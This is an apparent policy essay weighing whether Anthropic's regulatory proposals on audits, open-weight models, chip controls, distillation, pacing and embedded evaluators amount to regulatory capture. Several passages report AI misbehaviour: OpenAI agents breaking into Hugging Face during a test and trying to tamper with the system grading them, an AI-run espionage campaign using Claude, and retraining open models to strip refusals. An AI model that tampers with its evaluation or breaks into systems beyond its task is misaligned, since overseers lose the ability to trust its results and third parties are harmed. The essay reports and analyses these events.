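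The stronger reply is that Anthropic has not asked for audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Its framework proposes that complying with a federal regime should give a developer no immunity, safe harbour (a guarantee against liability for those who follow the rules) or presumption in its favour under state law. SB 53 and SB 315, which Anthropic supported, leave existing duties and remedies in place. In July 2024 the company proposed liability for catastrophes instead of enforcement before any harm occurs, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right.

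Declining immunity is different from asking for more liability. The obligations the framework would place on developers include new audits and reports, but no new right for victims to sue and no requirement to carry insurance. SB 315 also expressly creates no private right to sue over violations. An injured person would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law, which courts have barely applied to harm from frontier models. In such a case, a clean audit could help Anthropic argue that it took reasonable care, while a critical one, published on the company's own website, would help the person suing.

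## Open-weight models and chip export controls

Anthropic's most threatening competitors may be the companies that give their models away. A customer who downloads an open-weight model can run it on any suitable computer without paying the developer. Meta and Mistral publish such models, as do most leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (the maker of GLM).

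### Which open-weight developers the rules would cover

The size thresholds protect some of these companies but not others. Meta and Alibaba far exceed the revenue threshold in the state laws, while the smaller Chinese developers earn much less because it is hard to make money from something people can download for free. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

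The computing thresholds exempt more of them, at least for now. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, the largest of the three, would have needed 17 times as much computation to reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26, but less than twice as much to reach the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework. All three came out by January 2026, and their successors may have passed the lower threshold. Even then, their developers would be exempt from the framework unless they also met one of its financial tests.

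There was a good reason to lower the threshold that had nothing to do with open weights, although a critic could argue that Anthropic did it to catch open-weight models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed both OpenAI's GPT-5, which Epoch puts at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a rough estimate, and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch estimates at 3.3 × 10^25.

### Why published weights make some duties harder

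Anthropic's framework doesn't mention open-weight models. Its duties are formally the same for every covered developer, but several are written as if the developer still controls the model after release.

Recall is the clearest example. In extreme cases, the Anthropic framework would let an agency require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, and Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed". A closed developer can restrict access because the model runs on computers it controls. Anthropic had to do so that month, when the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They stayed offline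 for nearly three weeks. Meta could take a published model off its website, and a court might order American cloud companies to stop hosting it, but neither step would delete the copies on private or foreign computers.

Safeguards on open-weight models are also weaker. A closed developer can filter requests, train its model to refuse dangerous ones and close the accounts of people who persist. Someone who has downloaded a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without any filter. This matters under Anthropic's framework, which treats it as a violation if a developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". If two models are equally good at finding software vulnerabilities, the closed one might pass because its filters work, while the open one might fail because an evaluator can't assume that its safeguards will remain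 in place after it is downloaded.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the aim of the AEGIS draft in similar terms, writing in a reply to critics quoted by thezvi that a court should be able to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". The framework directs the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. Open-weight developers would still fail them more often, but for a safety reason, since the open model in the example is easier to misuse.

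A closed developer can watch for attacks after release and report them, while a company that publishes its model's parameters sees almost nothing of what happens to them afterward. This lightens the open-weight developer's reporting duty, because the framework's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it or has good reason to believe it occurred. The framework also counts the "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's parameters as an incident, but it doesn't specify whether this includes a stranger retraining a published model. If it does, an open-weight developer would have to report on people it can't identify.

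The period before release therefore matters far more for an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can start with a few trusted customers and expand if nothing goes wrong. If the government can't withdraw a model later, it has to use any blocking power before it has seen how people use the model, and a cautious regulator would want more evidence and time. The resulting delay could cost Meta much more than the tests.

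Fudan researchers Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that mandatory testing would cost Anthropic little but would burden startups, universities and the open-source community. The thresholds exempt most of those groups. The argument applies better to a large open-weight developer, which can afford the tests but might have to give up open release to pass them.

American testing rules would, however, do little about the strongest open-weight competitors, because Congress can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. It could forbid American businesses to use the model, but if it didn't, Meta would have to wait for approval while Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing. Anthropic would then lose at most one open-weight competitor and would still face Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Existing federal policy was lighter on open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.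 On safety, it didn't* (2026) says the White House's voluntary reviews covered certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly left out open ones.

### LeCun's accusation and Anthropic's answer

In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic and companies like it of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Anthropic had just reported a cyber-espionage campaign that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. LeCun was replying to Senator Chris Murphy, who had responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation.

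LeCun had his own interest, since his employer, Meta, was then the best-known American publisher of open models. He has held the same view since leaving the company at the end of 2025. In August 2026 he called the closed nature of American models a fundamental flaw, TechCentral.ie reported.

The espionage report was awkward evidence for a campaign against open models, because by Anthropic's account the attackers had used Claude, a closed one. Scepticism about a company's report on its own product was reasonable, but outside evidence has since made the general danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks harder to dismiss. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also concluded that publishing a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible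 risk of misuse". In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*.

Amodei answered the wider accusation in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the performance of leading American ones. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. The technology companies that signed it included Nvidia, Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's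 lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

Three days after the date on the letter, Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. Because the testing requirement would depend on capability, it could cover Moonshot or Z.ai regardless of their revenue if lawmakers adopted it without a financial threshold.

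The signatories agree with Amodei that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need capable models too. They have a good example. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in July 2026, Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack because of Claude's safeguards, so it used GLM instead, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Amodei doubts that the signatories' argument holds in every field. He says a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a defence would take years, so he wants testing to settle the question before release.

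Amodei's opposition to a ban is some of the best evidence against LeCun's theory. Banning American businesses from using Kimi or GLM would have directly helped Anthropic's sales, and Amodei acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. He argued that it would do nothing for safety, because it would apply to legitimate American businesses, and terrorists and hostile governments are unlikely to be among them. Opposing the ban wasn't very risky by then, since most of the industry was already against restrictions. Still, Anthropic could have used safety as a pretext for removing its cheapest competitors, and Amodei argued against the ban instead.

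### Chips

Chip controls could hurt Anthropic's open-weight competitors much more than testing would, because they restrict Chinese developers before a model exists. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to stop smuggling that evades existing controls. His June essay supported two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an updated version of OVERWATCH would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

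Chinese developers would lose the most from tighter chip export controls. The United States already has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Chip companies would also lose sales. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, although none had shipped. American businesses that use cheap Chinese models would lose later, if those models fell further behind. Anthropic might benefit as a chip buyer, because chips that can't go to China may go to American buyers.

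Amodei's main security argument is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States has, then use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This has little to do with open weights, since the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese military can use. China makes relatively few advanced chips, so he considers restricting its access to them the most direct way to stop it from building such AI. Many people without a stake in Anthropic agree, and in November 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

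Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has objected that export controls encourage China to develop its own chips and shut American companies out of the Chinese market. If he is right, the controls give the United States a temporary lead but leave it with less influence over Chinese AI afterwards. Amodei replies that policymakers should not treat AI like telecommunications, where the goal was to spread American technology, because AI could matter as much to military power as nuclear weapons do. Nvidia has at least as much money at stake as Anthropic. It got much of what it wanted in December 2025, when the Trump administration, after months of lobbying by Huang, agreed to let it sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

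Chip export controls do not fit the usual definition of regulatory capture, because they restrict chip sellers, not AI developers like Anthropic. They are closer to the oil import quotas Stigler described, which used state power against foreign competition. They also fit the theory of raising rivals' costs unusually well, since they make an essential input scarcer for Anthropic's Chinese rivals and cost Anthropic very little to comply with.

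Anthropic has accepted other costs to keep its technology from China. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by Chinese entities. Amodei has put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, which is the company's own estimate. A loss of $300 million would be about 7 per cent of its 2025 revenue. The restriction also made it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude, but it was still a large sacrifice for a company that was growing fast and needed money for computing power. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's own models also showed that it can't count on export controls hurting only its competitors.

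### Distillation

Distillation is training a model on a stronger model's answers. It lets a developer get some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for all the research and computation behind them. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using distillation to copy Claude on an industrial scale. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic cited distillation by Chinese competitors as a reason for tighter export controls.

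Amodei argues that distillation partly defeats the chip controls because it needs much less computation than training a model from scratch. He thinks it can bring China within a few months of the United States but can't put it ahead. His statement called for policies to deter distillation but didn't specify penalties. Anthropic's framework is more modest, proposing channels for developers to report distillation attacks to the government and to one another.

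Some proposals in Congress are mild too. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October 2026, would have a federal standards body define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026). One of its sponsors gave a commercial reason for the bill, saying that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Hansen (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026) goes further, supporting another House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and trade sanctions on the Chinese laboratories involved.

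Critics reply that developers use distillation all the time, often on their own models. They also consider Anthropic a poor advocate for intellectual property, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The July letter defended ordinary distillation but accepted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, and Amodei endorsed that part of the letter.

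The risk for open models is that enforcement will not stay targeted. Blocking fake accounts may be fairly simple, but a developer can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which are much harder to trace (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). A company that wants to use GLM has no easy way to check what went into its training. If using a distilled model carried legal risk, cautious companies might avoid all Chinese open models, including those that copied nothing. Advocates of open models warned of such de facto restrictions in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Such avoidance would give Anthropic much of the commercial benefit of the ban that Amodei opposes.

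### How much Anthropic has at stake

The value of these measures to Anthropic depends partly on how close open models are to replacing Claude. Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models as the time since the best closed models first performed as well as the best open ones do now.

| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general capability, early 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
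| Open and closed models, cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general capability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The general gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025. The British institute found that the cyber gap had shrunk from between six and ten months to between four and seven, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The real gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and argues that public tests understate the gap by almost half, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months.

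Even eight months is a short lead for a company whose investors value it at more than $1 trillion. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's growth. A company that charges premium prices for those tasks has a strong interest in keeping free alternatives from catching up. Wilcox (2026), in an opinion column for Blaze Media, calls open models Anthropic's "worst nightmare".

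Anthropic's sales don't yet show much damage from open models. Its annualized revenue grew more than elevenfold between October 2025 and October 2026, while open models stayed a few months behind. Many customers evidently pay for the best model available, or for reliability and support that a free download lacks.

But Anthropic's revenue is now so large that small percentage changes matter. If it forgoes $300 million a year by refusing Chinese-controlled customers, it could make up the loss by keeping about 0.4 per cent of its $81 billion run rate from moving to open models. The Chinese business would probably have grown too, which would raise that percentage. Chip controls and action against distillation could plausibly have an effect of that size if they put Chinese models a few months further behind.

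The premise that Anthropic would gain a competitive advantage is therefore stronger for Chinese open-weight developers than for startups. The exemptions spare most startups, and the few newly covered companies could afford the paperwork. Chinese open-weight developers already compete for Anthropic's customers, and chip controls would limit them whatever their size. Amodei wants the controls to keep Chinese models further behind American ones, which would also benefit his company. The premise is weaker for mandatory testing, the measure closest to LeCun's complaint, because American tests would leave the best Chinese models on the market.

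A wider gap between closed and open models also benefits the public, so it is hard to infer Anthropic's intent from its gain. The British institute describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's cyber concerns credible but warns that restrictions on access might favour large AI companies. Someone who cared only about Chinese military power would ask for the same chip controls as someone who cared only about Anthropic's sales. They would be more likely to disagree about banning Chinese models from American offices, a measure that Amodei opposed even though it would have protected Anthropic's sales.

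## The proposals to slow AI development and who would inspect the laboratories

Testing rules and chip controls affect who can build powerful AI models and when they can sell them. In September 2026 Amodei made a more unusual request, that the leading companies, including his own, improve their models more slowly. Economists usually suspect a cartel when competitors agree to do less, and critics used that word within days.

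### Two essays, eleven weeks apart

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he arrived at this forecast.

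He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with an employee's access, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, those limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, while keeping chips from China.

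Amodei preferred a law to an agreement even then. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers those that won't cooperate. But he expected laws to take time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime.

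Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moves most of this into a proposed federal statute. Mynavi News and Hot Air, a conservative commentary site hostile to the plan, both set out its five principles:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess a new frontier model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
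2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could be government staff or private organisations with a government licence.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety research would probably be exempt.
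5. Pacing. An agency would set levels of capability, with safety and security standards for each, and block models that reached a level without meeting its standards.

The speed limit is the newest idea. It would give people time to study a model before it helped build the next one, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The fifth principle is the broadest, because it would let the agency act against a model that posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power.

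### The cartel argument

Critics argue that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI would agree to limit what they produce, and that the government would either exempt the agreement from antitrust law or impose the limit itself. They say the companies now in the lead would stay there because nobody would be allowed to go faster.

The American Conservative argues that AI companies have a financial motive to support a slowdown. They spend enormous sums on training largely because their competitors do, and each would like to spend less if it could be sure that the others wouldn't overtake it. A common slowdown would give them that assurance. The magazine adds that the companies are not very profitable, which describes OpenAI better than Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Anthropic had two consecutive profitable quarters.

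A cartel also needs a way to detect cheating because, as Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), secret price cuts are the main threat to collusion. The American Conservative compares embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that once let railways detect one another's hidden discounts. The comparison is good because an inspector who can confirm that a company is being careful can also confirm that it has kept to an agreed pace. But a sincere safety agreement would need verification just as much, so the presence of inspectors doesn't help distinguish it from a cartel.

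Under a pacing agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike members of an ordinary cartel, could still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted and undercut each other's prices. Customers would lose by getting better models later, which American law does treat as a harm. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. The carmakers had allegedly held back a safety technology, while AI companies would hold back capabilities so that safety technology could catch up. But the agreement would have a similar legal form, and the companies would face a similar temptation to prolong the delay.

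The American Conservative's other precedent is a plan that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression, under which trade associations would have coordinated whole industries with government approval. Swope exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees, which the magazine calls the "frontier" threshold of its time. His ideas contributed to the National Recovery Administration, under which industries drafted their own codes of competition. Amodei's September plan involves an agreement among companies, so it is closer to this precedent than his November plan, in which an agency would set the limits. The comparison would also apply to the November plan if the agency took its standards from the companies.

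Il Foglio makes a different argument, that Anthropic is raising rivals' costs. Anthropic submits to evaluators voluntarily and then asks the government to impose them on everyone else, and Il Foglio says only compulsion can turn this restraint into an advantage. But compulsion might only remove a disadvantage. If evaluators cost each laboratory the same, a law would return Anthropic to the competitive position it had before it volunteered. It would gain an advantage only if the evaluators cost its competitors more.

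### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts will not consider the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts could treat a joint pause as illegal per se.

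Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, even if the federal government approves.

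The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A contract to stop is much riskier. Separate contracts with one shared auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. Notification, verification and penalties for companies that break the pause would make it more effective, but would also make the agreement easier to prove in court.

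Most other cooperation on safety, such as joint testing or shared research, is easier to defend because it doesn't limit anyone's output. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of an investigation may still deter it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial for pacing.

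In September, Amodei requested a waiver that *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes as permission for competing laboratories to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Amodei called the waiver narrow and said it was for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Critics still have good reason to be wary of it, because companies that meet to discuss when each will train its next model learn their competitors' plans.

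A statute would make the waiver largely unnecessary. As Felstead points out, a company that stops because the law requires it to is not conspiring with anyone. The companies may also lobby for such a law together. In 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against their trucking competitors, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to joint efforts to influence legislation, even those meant to damage a competitor. But the companies could not stop work together to pressure Congress into passing the law. The court ruled in 1990 that lawyers in Washington, DC had broken the law by jointly refusing court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees.

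The November proposals therefore avoid most of the antitrust problem, but that does not answer the charge of capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board had full legal authority to protect the established airlines. If a federal speed limit kept AI companies in their current ranking, it would lawfully do what a cartel could not, and critics would be right to object. Whether the charge holds depends on which companies the limit would slow.

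### Whether a slowdown would help the leader

Karpf objects to Amodei setting the pace partly because Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race". That was a fair description in September, but the order was less clear by the end of November. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei wrote that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

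With gaps that small, the wording of the speed limit could decide who gains from it. Suppose Anthropic finishes a better model on 1 January, Google finishes an equally good one on 1 March, and the law imposes a 90-day wait before a company can use a new model for research. If both companies have to wait, Anthropic can start on 1 April and Google on 30 May, so Anthropic keeps its two-month lead. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, Google can start on 1 March, a month before Anthropic, because its model only equals Anthropic's. A legislator worried about a cartel should therefore prefer the second version, although it is weaker on safety because the second company to reach a dangerous level would face no delay. Anthropic's own voluntary wait covers only models that advance the frontier.

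The leader would also give something up under a speed limit, even if everyone had to wait. The company with the best model has the best AI help with its research, and self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company that expected to win such a race would give up a lot by accepting a limit, while one that feared losing might want the limit very much. Anthropic was close enough to Google in November that either description is plausible, so the proposal is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

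The speed limit would burden new American laboratories less than the other principles would, because a company that is far behind will rarely have a model that triggers the wait. Embedded evaluators and security standards are closer to fixed costs. An agency might require isolated computing clusters like those Anthropic has begun to use for its most sensitive models, which would burden a small laboratory trying to reach the frontier more than the reports that state laws require.

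Chinese laboratories would gain from an American slowdown, because the law wouldn't bind them. Amodei estimated that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a single 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws on a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The columnist places Amodei's September essay in this category because Amodei assumes that China won't stop and wants export controls to keep it from catching up. But in the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

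The combination of pacing at home and chip controls abroad is the strongest support for the cartel argument, because American laboratories would compete less with one another and their cheapest foreign competitors would fall further behind. But a government that believed Amodei's account of the risks would need something like both measures, because slowing American laboratories without chip controls would give the lead to companies it can't inspect. A critic who rejects the combination therefore has to dispute the risk or propose a way to reduce it without reducing competition.

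### What Anthropic gave up by waiting

Anthropic says it has already slowed down. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its security was not good enough by January. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

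The delay could be expensive for Anthropic. Its sales were running at $81 billion a year in October. If they would otherwise have doubled over the following year, and the delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, the company would lose about $9 billion in revenue that year. This estimate is probably too high, because existing models keep selling and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would recover part of the lost time.

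Customers would hardly have noticed a gap in November. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month that it announced the delay. The company had also just finished its share offering, so it didn't have to explain a delayed model to investors while raising money. On 30 November its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading. One morning's price is weak evidence of how investors judged any single piece of news, but shares don't usually rise when investors think a company has given up its lead.

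According to a hostile post reproduced by Hot Air, Anthropic missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. The original November date and the reasons for changing it come from Amodei's account. The movement of staff makes the post's explanation less likely, because a company that was only late would want those engineers working on the model. An embedded evaluator with access to the training plans could settle the question, and publishing the answer would help Anthropic if its account is true.

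The new waiting period is a smaller sacrifice. Anthropic will keep models that advance the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to impose. He says the company may lengthen the wait. A company can reasonably do less alone than it asks of everybody, since if it waits while its competitors don't, it may lose its place without making anyone safer. But the shorter wait means Anthropic hasn't yet tried the rule it recommends for others.

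### The inspectors and their ties

An evaluator with an employee's access would see far more than the yearly auditor that Illinois requires. Amodei wants evaluators to check "nuts and bolts", meaning whether a company trains and deploys its models as it claims. Evaluators would also see the information that the company's competitors would most like to have. If one organisation had staff in every laboratory, its loyalty would matter for competition as well as for safety.

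Anthropic began by choosing its own inspector, agreeing in October to an assessment by METR. Amodei says the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators. thezvi doubts that any laboratory is delivering the full access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative and Hot Air complain instead that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic.

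| Alleged tie | What is established | What is only asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Friendships and shared offices | METR discloses both | That they have changed a finding |
| METR's funding | METR says it refuses money from AI laboratories but uses their models free of charge | That it depends on donors with a stake in Anthropic |
| Family | Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister | That he has influenced METR's work |
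| Accenture | Anthropic says it works with embedded evaluators | That it is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one |
| Control of all outside auditors | Nothing beyond the ties above | That the auditors are in practice part of Anthropic |

When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky left the foundation before he joined Anthropic. A critic needs another link to show a conflict of interest at METR, and The American Conservative offers one by stating that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. The article gives no grant, date or amount. METR refuses money from laboratories, but that doesn't contradict the claim, because Open Philanthropy is a foundation.

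This allegation overlaps heavily with Kevin Bass's claim about Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, because Moskovitz was Open Philanthropy's main funder. Critics who list the two separately are counting much the same money twice. If METR does depend on that money, the conflict of interest is real but indirect, because a donor whose charity holds Anthropic shares would be paying for inspections of Anthropic. METR could clear this up by publishing each large donation with its original source.

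The Accenture contract would be a more ordinary and more direct conflict of interest, since the company under inspection would be paying the inspector. The American Conservative puts the contract at $200 million a year but cites no document for the figure. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could survive losing the contract, but the executives who manage it would have a strong reason to keep the client happy. Company auditors work under the same pressure.

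Hot Air goes much further, claiming that Anthropic, its investors and its founders control the whole network of institutions that would do the inspecting. Its evidence is that the people involved have known, funded and sometimes married one another. These ties make a friendly inspection more likely, but they don't show that Anthropic can tell an evaluator what to write. They also fit the complaint about weak rules better than the complaint about excluding competitors. A friendly evaluator would have to be harsher on competitors than on Anthropic, or pass on their secrets, to keep them out, and neither site gives an example of this.

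METR's most damaging report on an Anthropic competitor so far was its investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face each published their own account, so outsiders can check METR's version against theirs. An embedded evaluator's findings will usually be much harder to check, because nobody else will have seen the evidence.

### Safeguards for independence

In its June framework, Anthropic anticipated much of this criticism. The framework would require an evaluator to have no financial interest in the developer, and individual reviewers to have no major conflicts of interest. If an evaluator was not disinterested enough, an agency could treat its review as a violation by the developer. Several other safeguards address particular ties, though Anthropic presents most of them as options.

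One is disclosure. To qualify, evaluators would certify their independence and might have to reveal their funding, pay, shareholdings, board seats and employment. This would settle the argument about METR's donors. The list doesn't mention friendship or family, although a regulator could read "conflict of interest" to include them. Disclosure also doesn't remove a tie, such as the staff friendships METR has already disclosed. The framework also suggests a waiting period before evaluators could take jobs in the industry, which would do more to stop an inspector from treating a laboratory as a future employer.

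Pooled funding would answer the objection to a contract like the one reported with Accenture. Developers would pay into a common fund, or the government would pay, so no evaluator would depend on a single company. If Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, its practice falls short of its own proposal. Evaluators paid from an industry fund would still depend on the established companies as a group. That wouldn't make them favour Anthropic over Google, but it might make them favour both over a newcomer, so government money is the better choice for anyone worried about barriers to entry.

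Random assignment would prevent a company from picking the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. This would also address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority, provided the law stopped a company from dismissing the evaluator assigned to it. But there are only a few qualified organisations, and many of their staff know one another, so a lottery would do little to make inspections more independent. It would work better after several years of public funding for new evaluators, which the framework also recommends.

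Using government evaluators would most fully answer the allegations about private donors and fees. Amodei's comparison with banking also implies government evaluators, since the supervisors stationed in large American banks work for public agencies and a bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. But his September essay named METR, a private body, as the example, and the November principles allow for either public staff or licensed organisations. The June framework is more definite, saying that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluators' whole job and might eventually replace them.

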